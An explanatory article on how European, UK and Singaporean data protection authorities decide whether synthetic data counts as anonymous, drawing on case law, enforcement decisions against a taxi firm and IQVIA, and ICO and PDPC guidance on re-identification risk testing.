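# When do regulators treat synthetic data as anonymous? From judging datasets to judging generative models

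## What is synthetic data, and when does the law treat data as anonymous?

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that a model or algorithm produces, usually to replace records about real people. A hospital that cannot freely share patient records may be able to share synthetic ones with similar statistical patterns. Statistical agencies have the same problem with census returns. Governments in the US, the UK and Israel have begun to use synthetic data for census releases, according to the computer scientists Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*.

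Organisations that make or sell synthetic data often describe it as anonymous. This label matters legally in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data. The authorities that enforce the GDPR have traditionally checked such claims by examining the released dataset. Since late 2024, European authorities have also set out how to examine a trained model, and some researchers, including Ganev and De Cristofaro, argue that synthetic data should be judged by examining the model that generated it.

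### From patient records to synthetic records

Suppose a hospital has a table of 8,000 patients, with one row for each and with names and patient numbers already removed. This table is the original dataset. Its columns hold age, sex, home district, diagnosis, length of stay and whether the patient came back within a month. Most rows resemble many others. For example, hundreds describe men in their seventies with hip fractures. But one row describes a 34-year-old woman from a small coastal district who has a rare metabolic disorder and stayed for 61 nights, and no other row resembles hers.

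The hospital uses it to train a generative model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model captures the overall patterns in the table, for instance that older patients stay longer and that patients with some diagnoses return more often. The hospital can then sample from the model. Each draw produces a new row, such as one describing a 71-year-old man with a hip fracture who stayed nine nights. The row need not correspond to anyone the hospital has treated. Eight thousand draws make a synthetic dataset as large as the original. Another eight thousand make a second dataset with different rows but much the same patterns.

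The case for calling the result anonymous is that synthetic rows do not correspond to real patients, but sometimes they do. Generative models can memorise training records and reproduce them exactly or nearly so, as Ganev and De Cristofaro note. Unusual records are especially exposed, because a model may be able to represent them accurately only by memorising them. If a synthetic row combined the coastal district, the rare disorder and a stay of about 61 nights, it would be hard to explain unless the model had memorised the record of the one real patient who fits.

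How much information an outsider can get depends on what the hospital shares and how. The hospital could draw one synthetic dataset, send it to researchers and delete the model. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe this as the usual workflow between about 2018 and 2022, carried over from older anonymisation techniques that turned one sensitive table into one safer table. The hospital could instead keep the model on its own servers and let researchers query it through an interface, drawing as many datasets as they liked or requesting only certain kinds of record, such as patients under 40 with metabolic disorders. Or it could give researchers the model, including its parameters, to run on their own machines. Commercial products have moved towards giving customers direct use of the model, and vendors advertise the unlimited supply of data.

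Security researchers use matching terms for an attacker's access. An attacker with no-box access sees only released data. One with black-box access can query the model but cannot inspect its parameters, while one with white-box access can inspect them.

Two kinds of attack come up often in this field. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the original dataset. If the table covers only cancer patients, anyone who learns that a neighbour is in it also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Attribute inference means working out an unknown fact about a person from known facts and the released data or model. For example, a colleague who knows the 34-year-old's age, district and weeks of absence might try to work out her diagnosis. The best-known formal defence is differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's record can change what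 a computation produces. Developers of generative models usually achieve it by adding random noise during training.

### What anonymous status changes, and what it leaves alone

Under the GDPR, the synthetic table is either anonymous or personal data, with no intermediate status for data that is merely much safer than the original. If it is anonymous, the hospital can share it with anyone, for any purpose and for as long as it likes, without needing a legal basis under the GDPR or owing patients the duties that apply to their data. Otherwise, stricter rules apply than for most personal data, because health data belongs to the GDPR's special categories.

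Training the model uses real patients' records, whether or not its output is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public consultation on 7 July 2026. Under the draft, processing personal data to obtain anonymous data is still processing personal data. The hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to process the records. It therefore needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, because these are health records, an exemption under Article 9(2).

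The EDPB relaxes this a little where anonymisation is part of the same activity as the earlier processing and serves the same purposes. Controllers may then presume that the earlier legal basis and exemption also cover the anonymisation. A hospital that trained a model to sell synthetic records to an insurer could hardly rely on that presumption, because it collected the original records to treat people. The hospital must also tell patients that it will use their data to produce anonymous data, and document the process and the tests it ran. It need not delete the original table for the synthetic one to count as anonymous, but the original remains personal data for the hospital as long as it keeps it.

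### The legal test

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, defines anonymous information as everything else. Whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. The EDPB first asks whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous.

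Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical record relates to the patient through its content. A car's service history relates to the mechanic through its purpose once an employer uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi firm collects to plan routes relates to the drivers through its effect if it also shows when they take breaks. The EDPB says that the link to a person need not be apparent and may emerge only after further processing. Its example is aggregate statistics, from which known techniques can sometimes extract facts about individuals. In principle, the same reasoning seems to cover a synthetic table whose rows appear to be about nobody, if someone could use it to recover the 34-year-old's stay in hospital.

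The EDPB describes identifying a person as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits. In the hospital's table, age, district and diagnosis identify the 34-year-old woman in the same way, even though her name has been removed.

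Most disputes are about how to interpret the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has defined it largely by what it excludes. A means does not count if the chance of identification is in reality insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or is prohibited by law. The EDPB adds a list of objective factors: the properties of the data, the context of release and any lasting restrictions on access, the additional information that someone could obtain and what it would cost them, and the technology available now or foreseeable soon. A re-identification technique also counts if a business partner lacks the skill to use it but could easily hire a firm that has it.

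On several points the EDPB reads the phrase strictly:

- It warns against relying on an attacker's supposed lack of motivation, which is hard to demonstrate and may change.
- It accepts that people generally obey the law, but evidence of a concrete risk can rebut that assumption, for example where breaches have already happened in comparable situations.
- A contractual ban on re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition. It can only complement technical measures.

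For data to be anonymous, the likelihood of identification must be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero. The EDPB's legal analysis sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Authorities put the standard into practice using technical criteria they have applied since a 2014 European opinion (singling out, linkability and inference). Better techniques or newly available information can later make anonymous data personal again, and whoever then processes it is responsible for that processing under the GDPR.

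A dataset as a whole is anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every individual in it, so a low average risk is not enough. If the hospital's synthetic table protects 7,999 patients very well but exposes one unusual patient, the hospital has to treat the whole table as containing personal data, unless it separates the exposed part and handles it differently.

### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

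The yardstick refers to means, and different people have different means. Two judgments established what follows from that.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a German citizen objected that federal websites stored his internet protocol (IP) address and the times of his visits. The address was dynamic (it changed with each new connection), and only his internet provider could match it to his name. The German court that referred the case to the CJEU described two views. Under the "objective" view, the address was personal data for everyone because someone, here the provider, could use it to identify him. Under the "relative" view, it was personal data for the provider but not for a website operator that lacked the provider's information.

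The CJEU considered what the operator could realistically obtain. According to the court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016), a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator that has the legal means to identify the visitor with the provider's help. Such means appeared to exist in Germany, where an operator could turn to the competent authority after a cyberattack, and the authority could obtain the information from the provider. The address could therefore be personal data even if the operator did not hold the provider's records, but the existence of those records was not enough on its own. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive whose Recital 26 was worded almost the same as the GDPR's.

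The second judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, dates from 4 September 2025 and concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under alphanumeric codes. Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Between nuance and caution* that Deloitte had no access to the registration data and could not link comments to names. Several commenters complained that the SRB had never told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The EU's General Court then annulled the EDPS's decision.

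On appeal, the CJEU set that ruling aside and sent the case back. Its summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), contains three findings. First, comments that express someone's opinion relate to that person, with no need to analyse their purpose or effect further. Second, pseudonymised data need not be personal data "in all cases and for every person", because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Third, the duty to inform people about recipients arises when the controller collects the data, so it depends on whether the people were identifiable to the SRB at that time, not on whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte.

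The second finding rests on the recital. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), from the law blog Data Protection Report, explains that if pseudonymised data were always personal for everyone, the recital's reference to "means reasonably likely to be used" would lose its practical effect. The finding holds only if Deloitte is not able to undo the pseudonymisation. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's recital on identifiability corresponds to the GDPR's.

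The EDPB's draft applies this to a case close to the invented one. A hospital sends excerpts from patient records, which do not identify anyone by themselves, to a research institute that decides for itself how to use them. Whether the excerpts are personal data for the institute depends on the institute's own means of identifying the patients. If the institute only processed the excerpts on the hospital's behalf, the answer for both would depend on the hospital's means. By the same logic, a synthetic table could be personal data for the hospital, which still has the original records to compare it with, and anonymous for the institute, which has no such records.

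Even under this relative approach, if the institute is reasonably likely to pass the table on, and one cannot rule out that the next recipient has the means to identify patients, the EDPB treats the table as personal data for that transfer, for the next recipient's processing and indirectly for the institute. A public release reaches more people who might have such means. In *OC v Commission*, a case about an EU press release, the CJEU took into account the research skills of investigative journalists because they were the intended readers. The form of release also matters, because a researcher who can query the hospital's model or inspect its parameters has means that the reader of a single synthetic table lacks.

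### The Digital Omnibus has not changed the definition

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relativity into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have added three sentences to Article 4(1), according to the lawyer Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*. Under the new wording, information would not necessarily be personal data just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The Commission presented the change as a response to *EDPS v SRB*, the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, warned that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept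 of personal data".

Member states' governments sided with the critics. A compromise text of 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition, and on 21 October the governments, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The relative approach remains, in a narrower form, in new rules on pseudonymisation. Under a draft from early September, which Tar (2026) described in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an organisation unable to identify the individual.

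None of this is law yet, and as of early December 2026, Article 4(1) and Recital 26 of the GDPR remain unchanged. The European Parliament still has to settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and Commission. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament to do so in February 2027. A companion proposal on the EU's AI Act reached provisional agreement in May 2026, but it never included the GDPR amendments.

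For synthetic data, the Council's work outside the definition may matter more than the definition itself. An earlier Council of the EU negotiating paper described a new Article 29a that would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation. Rudl reports that the October position still gives the EDPB a role in ensuring that both techniques are interpreted uniformly.

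## How have authorities judged whether a released dataset is anonymous?

It is hard to check directly whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify a person in a table, so European authorities have usually assessed the three risks set out in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party, an advisory body on data protection and the EDPB's predecessor, wrote the opinion under the 1995 directive, which required anonymous data to be beyond identification but did not explain how to achieve or test that. Authorities kept using the three risks as criteria after the GDPR replaced the directive.

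### Singling out, linkability and inference

Singling out means isolating some or all of the records that identify a person in a dataset. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in its current guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* Suppose these are a week's COVID-19 admissions in part of south London, from the very start of the pandemic:

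| Record | Hospital area | Age | What makes it unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lambeth | Twenties | Age alone |
| 2 | Lambeth | Fifties | Age and area together |
| 3 | Southwark | Fifties | Age and area together |
| 4 | Lambeth | Sixties | Age alone |
| 5 | Southwark | Seventies | Nothing (same as record 6) |
| 6 | Southwark | Seventies | Nothing (same as record 5) |

Four of the six records are unique, but the ICO does not conclude that four people are identifiable. It picks out record 1, because few young people were in hospital with COVID-19 at that point and a news story might supply the other details needed to identify the patient. In the ICO's view, an outsider needs both a row that can be told apart from the others and other information that links it to a real person, or at least makes it possible to treat that person differently.

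Linkability means being able to connect two or more records about the same person or group, within one database or across two. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example replaces names with codes, and a pharmacy chain happens to use the same codes:

| Source | Code | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | K7Q2 | Woman, 34, rare metabolic disorder |
| Hospital | M4T9 | Man, 71, hip fracture |
| Pharmacy | K7Q2 | Collects medicine in a coastal town on Fridays |
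| Pharmacy | M4T9 | Collects medicine in the capital, no fixed day |

When two files use the same code for each person, anyone with both can easily link their records and learn, for example, where to find a 34-year-old woman with a rare disorder on a Friday. An attacker can also link records without shared codes. The film service Netflix published more than 100 million ratings by almost 500,000 customers, after removing identifying details and slightly altering the ratings. According to the Article 29 Working Party, researchers found that they could isolate 99% of customers' records using eight ratings, with dates accurate only to within 14 days. The ICO says the researchers then used the Internet Movie Database, a public website, to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

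Inference means deducing the value of one attribute, with significant probability, from the values of others. In the Working Party's example, a French organisation has reduced dates of birth to years and cut postcodes to their first three digits. Its five records, all of men, then fall into two groups:

| Group | Records | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Born in 1957, postcode starting 750 | 3 | One heart attack, two cholesterol |
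| Born in 1964, postcode starting 750 | 2 | Two heart attacks |

Nobody can tell which of the two records in the second group belongs to a particular man born in 1964. But both records list a heart attack, so anyone who knows he is in the dataset can infer that he had one. A little variety in the diagnoses barely helps. In a longer version of the example, all but one of the men born in 1964 had a heart attack, so guessing that a particular man had one would usually be right.

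### What happens when a dataset fails a criterion

The Working Party rated seven anonymisation techniques against the three criteria, and none met all of them with certainty. Replacing names with codes removed none of the three risks. Grouping people so that several share the same age range and district (k-anonymity) removed the risk of singling out, but not linkability or inference. Differential privacy was rated highest, though the Working Party said only that each risk "may not" remain.

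The Working Party held that a process meeting all three criteria would withstand the methods of identification that people are most likely to use. It did not hold that failing any one criterion makes data personal, which would have ruled out almost everything as anonymous. If a process fails one, the controller should carry out "a thorough evaluation of the identification risks", and give it to the authority where national law requires the authority to assess or authorise the process. The EDPB's 2026 draft revises the criteria but keeps this evaluation.

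The opinion lists contextual factors to consider in the evaluation, though it contains no template. The factors include the nature of the original data, the number of people in it, the controls on access, the public information that recipients could combine with it, and how attractive the data would be to an attacker. Releasing data to a few named researchers therefore calls for a different assessment from publishing it on the internet. The Working Party also warned controllers not to "release and forget" and said they should check regularly for new risks.

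### The criteria assume that each row belongs to someone

The Working Party defined a dataset as a collection of records, each relating to one person, and most of the techniques it examined alter those records. For example, a controller might add noise to people's heights so that they are accurate only to within 10 centimetres, swap values between rows, or replace a city with a region. Noise makes a record less reliable, but the record still derives from a single person.

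This makes the first two criteria easy to apply to an altered copy of real records. Singling out means finding someone's row, and linking means joining it to another row about the same person. Both are harder to interpret for the synthetic rows drawn from the hospital's model. The row for a 71-year-old man with a hip fracture comes from parameters fitted to 8,000 patients, so it may be unique in the synthetic table and still describe no real person. The table could also reveal something about the 34-year-old woman without containing a row that matches hers, for example if the model produces an unusual cluster of rows only because she was in the original dataset.

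The inference criterion does not require a matching row, so it carries over to synthetic data more easily. However, its definition is broad enough to cover ordinary statistical knowledge. If a synthetic table accurately shows that patients with a certain disorder stay for about two months, a reader can infer the probable length of stay of a patient who was never in the original dataset. On a literal reading, the table fails the criterion even though the hospital has not leaked that patient's record.

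The Working Party also argued that if a transport company strips identifiers from individual travel records but keeps the raw records, the stripped version remains personal data for everyone. To make its release anonymous, the company would have to delete the raw data and publish only high-level statistics, such as the percentage difference in passenger numbers between Mondays and Tuesdays. This rule makes some sense for altered copies, because whoever holds the raw records can match them to rows in the copy. But it fits poorly with later case law, including *EDPS v SRB*, under which data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another.

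The opinion does go beyond single, finished tables when it discusses differential privacy, which the Working Party treated mainly as a way to answer queries about data that the controller keeps. Someone may be able to expose one person by combining the answers to many queries, even if each answer is harmless by itself, so the Working Party advised controllers to keep a record of the queries. The same concern arises when researchers can draw unlimited synthetic datasets from a model.

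### The UK's motivated intruder

The UK's version of the GDPR applies the same test of means reasonably likely to be used. The ICO published its current anonymisation guidance on 28 March 2025, according to *About this guidance* (2025), and has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law that June. The guidance treats singling out and linkability as the two key indicators of identifiability. Inference is not a key indicator, but inferred information is personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, even if it is wrong. For example, if a £500,000 house purchase suggests that the buyer earns about £100,000 a year, that estimate is the buyer's personal data whatever they actually earn.

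To assess the risk, the ICO recommends starting with the "motivated intruder" test. The lawyers' society SCL, in *ICO publishes anonymisation guidance*, describes the intruder as a determined person with access to resources who tries to identify individuals from the anonymised data. In the ICO's 2012 code of practice, the intruder starts with no prior knowledge but is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public documents, and may question people who know more. The ICO did not assume that the intruder had hacking skills or specialist equipment, or would commit burglary.

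A hospital could run such a test by giving a pseudonymised version of its patient table to a capable colleague who has never worked with the data. If the colleague could identify the 34-year-old woman through local news and social media, the table would fail.

Passing this test would not be enough to show that the data is anonymous. Under the current guidance, organisations should also consider unauthorised access, including by hackers and rogue employees, and what doctors, relatives, friends and colleagues already know. For example, the woman's employer might recognise her 61-night stay even if the hospital's intruder did not.

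The risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote", which the ICO explains need not mean zero. Organisations should consider what is reasonably likely in the circumstances and can disregard purely hypothetical possibilities. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and the kind of release. Data released to the public needs stronger protection than data shared with a few known recipients. Organisations must document and justify their conclusion and keep it under review.

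Courts have also used the motivated intruder as a standard. In the UK case *Spivack*, the question was what such an intruder could obtain, according to the barristers' chambers 5 Essex in *The Data Brief*. Small datasets raise concerns, but the case confirmed that there is no fixed rule against releasing them.

### Taxi journeys in Denmark

Authorities in Denmark and France have each had to decide whether a company was right to claim that its data was anonymous. Both cases concerned real people's records that the company had pseudonymised or stripped of names, not synthetic data.

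The Danish authority inspected the taxi company Taxa 4x35 in autumn 2018. The company said it made booking records anonymous after two years because it no longer needed to identify the customers, but it deleted only their names. It held records of 8,873,333 trips, according to the EDPB's *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019). The law firm Njord Law reported that the company kept customers' telephone numbers for another three years because the number was the key to its database and the company considered it necessary for product and business development.

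GDPR.eu's *Data anonymization and GDPR compliance* quotes the authority as finding that the data was not anonymous, because anyone could still use the telephone number to link a trip to a person, including the pick-up and drop-off addresses. According to JD Supra's summary, the authority also rejected the company's technical excuse, finding that a controller cannot keep data three years longer than necessary just because its database makes deletion difficult.

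On 25 March 2019 the authority proposed a fine of 1.2 million Danish kroner, its first proposed fine under the GDPR. In Denmark the authority only recommends such a fine, after which the police investigate and the courts decide. Anonymity was easy to judge in this case because a telephone number already in the record was enough to identify a customer.

### Prescription histories in France

The data in a recent French case had gone through much more processing. On 26 May 2026, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined IQVIA Operations France €5 million over two health data warehouses. The company conducts studies for itself and for drug companies. One warehouse receives data from about 14,000 pharmacies and the other from several thousand doctors, according to the CNIL's *Health data* (2026). In its promotional material, IQVIA described the pharmacy warehouse as following 20 million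 patients over time.

The CNIL fined IQVIA for breaches that included weak security, failure to inform patients and studies conducted without a legal basis, not for a failed anonymisation as such. IQVIA's defence was that the data was anonymous, so those rules did not apply. It raised this argument only in October 2025, a month after *EDPS v SRB*. Until then it had treated the data as personal and had obtained the CNIL's authorisation for both warehouses on that basis.

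PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA EUR5m for health data warehouse breaches* (2026) reports that when a pharmacist recorded a sale, software extracted the prescription details, the patient's year of birth and sex, and a code computed from the patient's national health insurance number. One outside company scrambled the code again, and a second transformed it further before the data reached the pharmacy warehouse. The warehouse therefore contained no names or insurance numbers.

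But each patient kept the same code across purchases, even at different pharmacies. Anyone with access to the warehouse could therefore collect all of one patient's purchases and reconstruct the course of treatment. In the doctors' warehouse, a patient's code was specific to each doctor, but the records were more detailed, covering diagnoses, symptoms, allergies, weight, vaccinations, sick leave, marital status and number of children.

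The rapporteur (the official who presents the case to the CNIL's sanctions panel) showed how someone could link a patient's code to a name. He searched open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases, in particular a support group for spinal muscular atrophy. Members had posted under their own names about their prescriptions and about when and where they had been treated. These details were enough to isolate and identify a patient in the pharmacy data warehouse within minutes, using an ordinary internet connection. The panel held that if reasonable means can identify even one person, the whole dataset is personal data.

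IQVIA replied that it did not intend to identify patients and that its contracts prohibited identification. The CNIL rejected both arguments, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in *Anonymisation through the eyes of the French Data Protection Authority* (2026). The CNIL considered technical capacity and disregarded motive. A contractual ban may reduce the risk, but it does not make identification "prohibited by law" in the CJEU's sense. The EDPB took the same position on both in its draft that July.

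IQVIA could not rely on *EDPS v SRB* either. In that case, Deloitte had only received coded comments from the SRB, whereas IQVIA had specified how software should extract the data and how other companies should pseudonymise it. The CNIL therefore treated IQVIA as the controller for the whole chain of processing, starting at the pharmacy counter.

Parts of this reasoning would be hard to apply to synthetic data. A synthetic table need not contain a persistent identifier, because its rows do not track real patients over time. The Facebook search is more relevant, because if a generative model had memorised the treatment history of someone with a rare disease, the same posts might lead to that person. But an investigator who found a matching row would first have to work out whether the model had copied a real record or produced the match by chance. That question did not arise with IQVIA's records,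 which described real patients.

### Did the authorities demand zero risk?

Critics have long complained that European authorities set a standard that useful data can hardly meet. Some of the wording in the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion supports them. It said that anonymisation should be as permanent as erasure, and that an effective solution prevents "all parties" from singling out, linking or inferring anything. After its publication, two lawyers, van Quathem and Cooper, wrote that the standard was not easy to meet because data would remain personal if any party could connect it to someone, even if the recipient could not. *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014* (El Emam and Álvarez, 2015) called for a practical assessment of whether organisations could implement the opinion's main recommendations and whether these matched best practice among disclosure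 control specialists.

The IQVIA decision has revived the complaint. As translated in Charles Russell Speechlys' *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*, the CNIL found that pseudonymisation had "merely the effect of reducing the risks" of connecting the data to patients, without eliminating them. If eliminating every risk were the test, hardly any person-level data could pass. Stephenson Harwood argue more narrowly that the CNIL showed that means of identification existed but did not assess how likely IQVIA was to use them. They think the ICO would have assessed this.

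The law does not appear to demand zero risk. The Working Party accepted that some risk is inherent in anonymisation, and told controllers to assess its likelihood and severity. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2026), confirmed on 13 February that pseudonymised data can be anonymous, but only if the risk of identification is insignificant, a standard it took from the CJEU's judgment in *OC v Commission*.

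The Conseil d'État was ruling on earlier CNIL fines against GERS and other companies that handled data from doctors and pharmacies. They too had replaced names with codes but kept ages, illnesses, treatments and the dates, sometimes the exact times, of consultations or purchases. The court found that the CNIL had assessed the risk of re-identification concretely, according to *France's highest administrative court upholds CNIL's standard on anonymization*, a post on the law firm Covington's blog. Ordinary spreadsheet software and the companies' own code lists were enough to connect the codes to particular patients and medical acts. It did not matter whether the companies had ever done this.

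The narrower criticism is harder to dismiss, because identifying someone may be easy but still unlikely if nobody who holds the data has a reason to attempt it. The ICO gives weight to who might want access to the data and how likely they are to try, whereas the CNIL gives no weight to motive.

That difference probably would not have changed the result for IQVIA. A determined person who searches public Facebook groups closely resembles the ICO's motivated intruder, and the search took minutes. The two approaches are more likely to give different results when identification is possible but takes rare expertise or considerable effort. Neither the taxi company nor the French health companies had made identification that difficult.

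## What have authorities said about synthetic data?

The taxi and prescription cases involved real people's records. On synthetic data, authorities have written guidance and commented on particular tools. Ganev and De Cristofaro say regulators are interested in synthetic data but have stopped short of issuing specific guidance. That is roughly right for the UK, where the ICO gives the subject about three pages in a guide to eight technologies, but Singapore has published a handbook of about 60 pages. France's CNIL has given its view of one tool for measuring risk and, according to the vendor, of one method for generating the data.

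### The ICO makes no presumption either way

The ICO's *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023) is general guidance for data protection officers and technical staff. The ICO first drafted guidance on these technologies in May 2021, together with its anonymisation guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *New ICO guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. The anonymisation guidance was not yet final in 2023, so the PETs guidance refers readers to a draft for details on judging identifiability.

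The ICO assesses whether each technology provides "output privacy", meaning that it reduces the risk of someone obtaining or inferring personal information from the result of the processing. Synthetic data does not inherently provide it, according to the ICO. Differential privacy is the only technology in the comparison that does so without qualification, and the ICO notes that organisations can combine it with synthetic data.

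In the ICO's view, whether a synthetic dataset is anonymous depends on whether someone could infer from it the personal information that the organisation used to model it. The ICO says the organisation should consider how identifiable people are in the synthetic data and what an attacker would learn by identifying them. On this approach, the hospital would examine its 8,000 synthetic rows rather than the model that produced them. But the ICO warns that some generation methods have proved vulnerable to membership inference, attribute disclosure and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model). It does not require organisations to test for any of these attacks.

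The ICO distinguishes fully synthetic data, in which an algorithm generates every variable, from partially synthetic data. In its example of partially synthetic data, a hospital replaces the place and time of each emergency admission with synthetic values but keeps the real cause. Each row still belongs to a real patient, so the claim that "these rows describe nobody" does not apply. Partially synthetic data is closer to the altered copies that the Article 29 Working Party had in mind in 2014.

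The ICO suggests either suppressing unusual records or using differential privacy. The hospital could delete the 34-year-old woman's row before training, or train the model with enough noise that her record barely affects it. Either choice would make the synthetic data less useful to anyone studying her disorder. The ICO accepts that organisations will sometimes fail to find an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness, and gives the example of fraud detection, which depends on outliers. A bank that needs synthetic data to preserve its most unusual transactions may have to treat the result as personal data.

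The ICO would accept less differential privacy noise for a trusted research environment, a secure setting where attacks are less likely, than for a public release. It gives no figure for the privacy budget, the parameter that controls how much an output can reveal. It says organisations should adjust the budget and reassess until the risk is remote, and consult an outside expert if they cannot do this themselves.

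In an example from the ICO, a hospital shares information with researchers who study regional trends in COVID-19. The hospital generates synthetic data for them, "possibly in combination with differential privacy to achieve effective anonymisation". The ICO does not explain when synthesis alone would be enough.

### Singapore's conditional presumption

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* on 15 July 2024 and revised it on 20 July 2026, two weeks after the EDPB adopted its draft on anonymisation. The guide gives advice and does not state the law authoritatively, and Singapore applies its own data protection act rather than the GDPR. It covers only fully synthetic data, and its detailed steps are for tables. Its references include the ICO's work on privacy-enhancing technologies, a 2023 blog post on synthetic data by Spain's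 data protection authority (AEPD), and research on validating synthetic data that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in 2023.

The PDPC is more willing than the ICO to treat synthetic data as outside data protection law. It describes synthetic data as generally fictitious and says that it may not be personal data on its own, though it is "not inherently risk-free". In discussing data breaches, the PDPC says that fully synthetic data is generally not personal data if the organisation built good data protection practice into the generation process and then assessed the risk of re-identification as low. An organisation that skipped the assessment could not easily rely on this. Even an organisation that met both conditions should investigate if it loses a synthetic dataset that it did not intend to publish, and watch for signs that someone has re-identified people.

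The PDPC recommends five steps: know the data, prepare it, generate the synthetic data, assess the risk of re-identification and manage the remaining risk. Much of the protection comes before generation. The hospital would extract only the columns it needs, remove or pseudonymise direct identifiers, and replace exact values with ranges where researchers do not need the detail. It should consider removing outliers if the risk is high and the researchers do not need them. If the researchers do need them, the hospital should expect a higher risk for those patients and add other safeguards.

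One piece of this advice is doubtful. The PDPC suggests that when an organisation wants to balance the categories in its data, generating more outliers can reduce the problem they pose. This might work if the model has learned a pattern from several unusual people, but if it has memorised one patient, a dozen synthetic patients who closely resemble her could make her easier to detect.

The intended use also affects what the synthetic data must preserve. Developers testing a hospital's booking software need dates in the right format, plausible ages and valid diagnosis codes, but not the real relationship between diagnosis and length of stay. For software testing, the PDPC therefore advises organisations to preserve only formats and permitted values. Researchers need the statistical relationships, and the risk is higher when the synthetic data reproduces them closely.

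### What the PDPC wants organisations to test

The PDPC recommends simulating attacks to judge the risk. Reading through the rows for real people is not enough, because synthetic data usually does not replicate its training records. In the PDPC's example, an attacker infers from synthetic data about a community hospital's patients that the original dataset probably contained exactly one man over 80 with diabetes, and that his income was between $100,000 and $200,000. The attacker also knows, from social media and private knowledge, that an 86-year-old man with diabetes is a patient there and that the hospital has no other diabetic man over 80. The attacker therefore learns this patient's approximate income, even if the synthetic data contains no copy of his record.

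Such tests also have to separate leakage from ordinary statistical knowledge, which the inference criterion in the 2014 European opinion does not do. The PDPC does this by comparing the attack's success against people in the original dataset with a baseline, such as its success against people outside it. It suggests holding back about a fifth of the records from training to provide this baseline. Only success above the baseline counts as leakage about the people whose records trained the model.

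In its annex on risks, the PDPC describes membership inference as a fourth kind of attack, alongside singling out, linkability and attribute inference, although the main text still refers to three key attacks. The PDPC adds that the risk depends on how much of the population the original dataset covers. An attacker has a better chance of correctly guessing that a group of people is in a dataset covering 90% of a population than in one covering 20%. With 90% coverage, guessing "yes" for everyone would usually be right, even without the synthetic data.

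The PDPC has changed how it treats similarity metrics. Its 2024 *Proposed Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* described risk assessment as generally based on attacks and referred readers to an annex for methods. The 2026 revision divides the methods into two groups. Statistical metrics measure the distance between synthetic and original records, and the PDPC calls them a baseline check that the model has not reproduced exact rows. Attack-based metrics estimate how often an attacker would succeed.

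An annex sets out five approaches contributed by researchers, public bodies and companies. One comes from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. It uses both groups but warns that distance metrics may underestimate the real risk. It calls them "sanity checks" and says organisations should not rely on them in isolation. GovTech also runs simulated attacks, including a membership inference attack. It recommends aiming them at people with rare characteristics, because a random sample of targets may also make the risk look too low. For the hospital, this means deliberately attacking the 34-year-old woman's record instead of relying on a random draw of patients to include it.

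This is stricter than common practice. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the European Commission used similarity metrics to assess the privacy of synthetic data generated from cancer patients' records. They also report that half of the leading vendors rely on such metrics alone to demonstrate privacy to their clients. A hospital that bought from one of these vendors could have synthetic data that passes every test offered and still lack the attack-based evidence that GovTech considers necessary.

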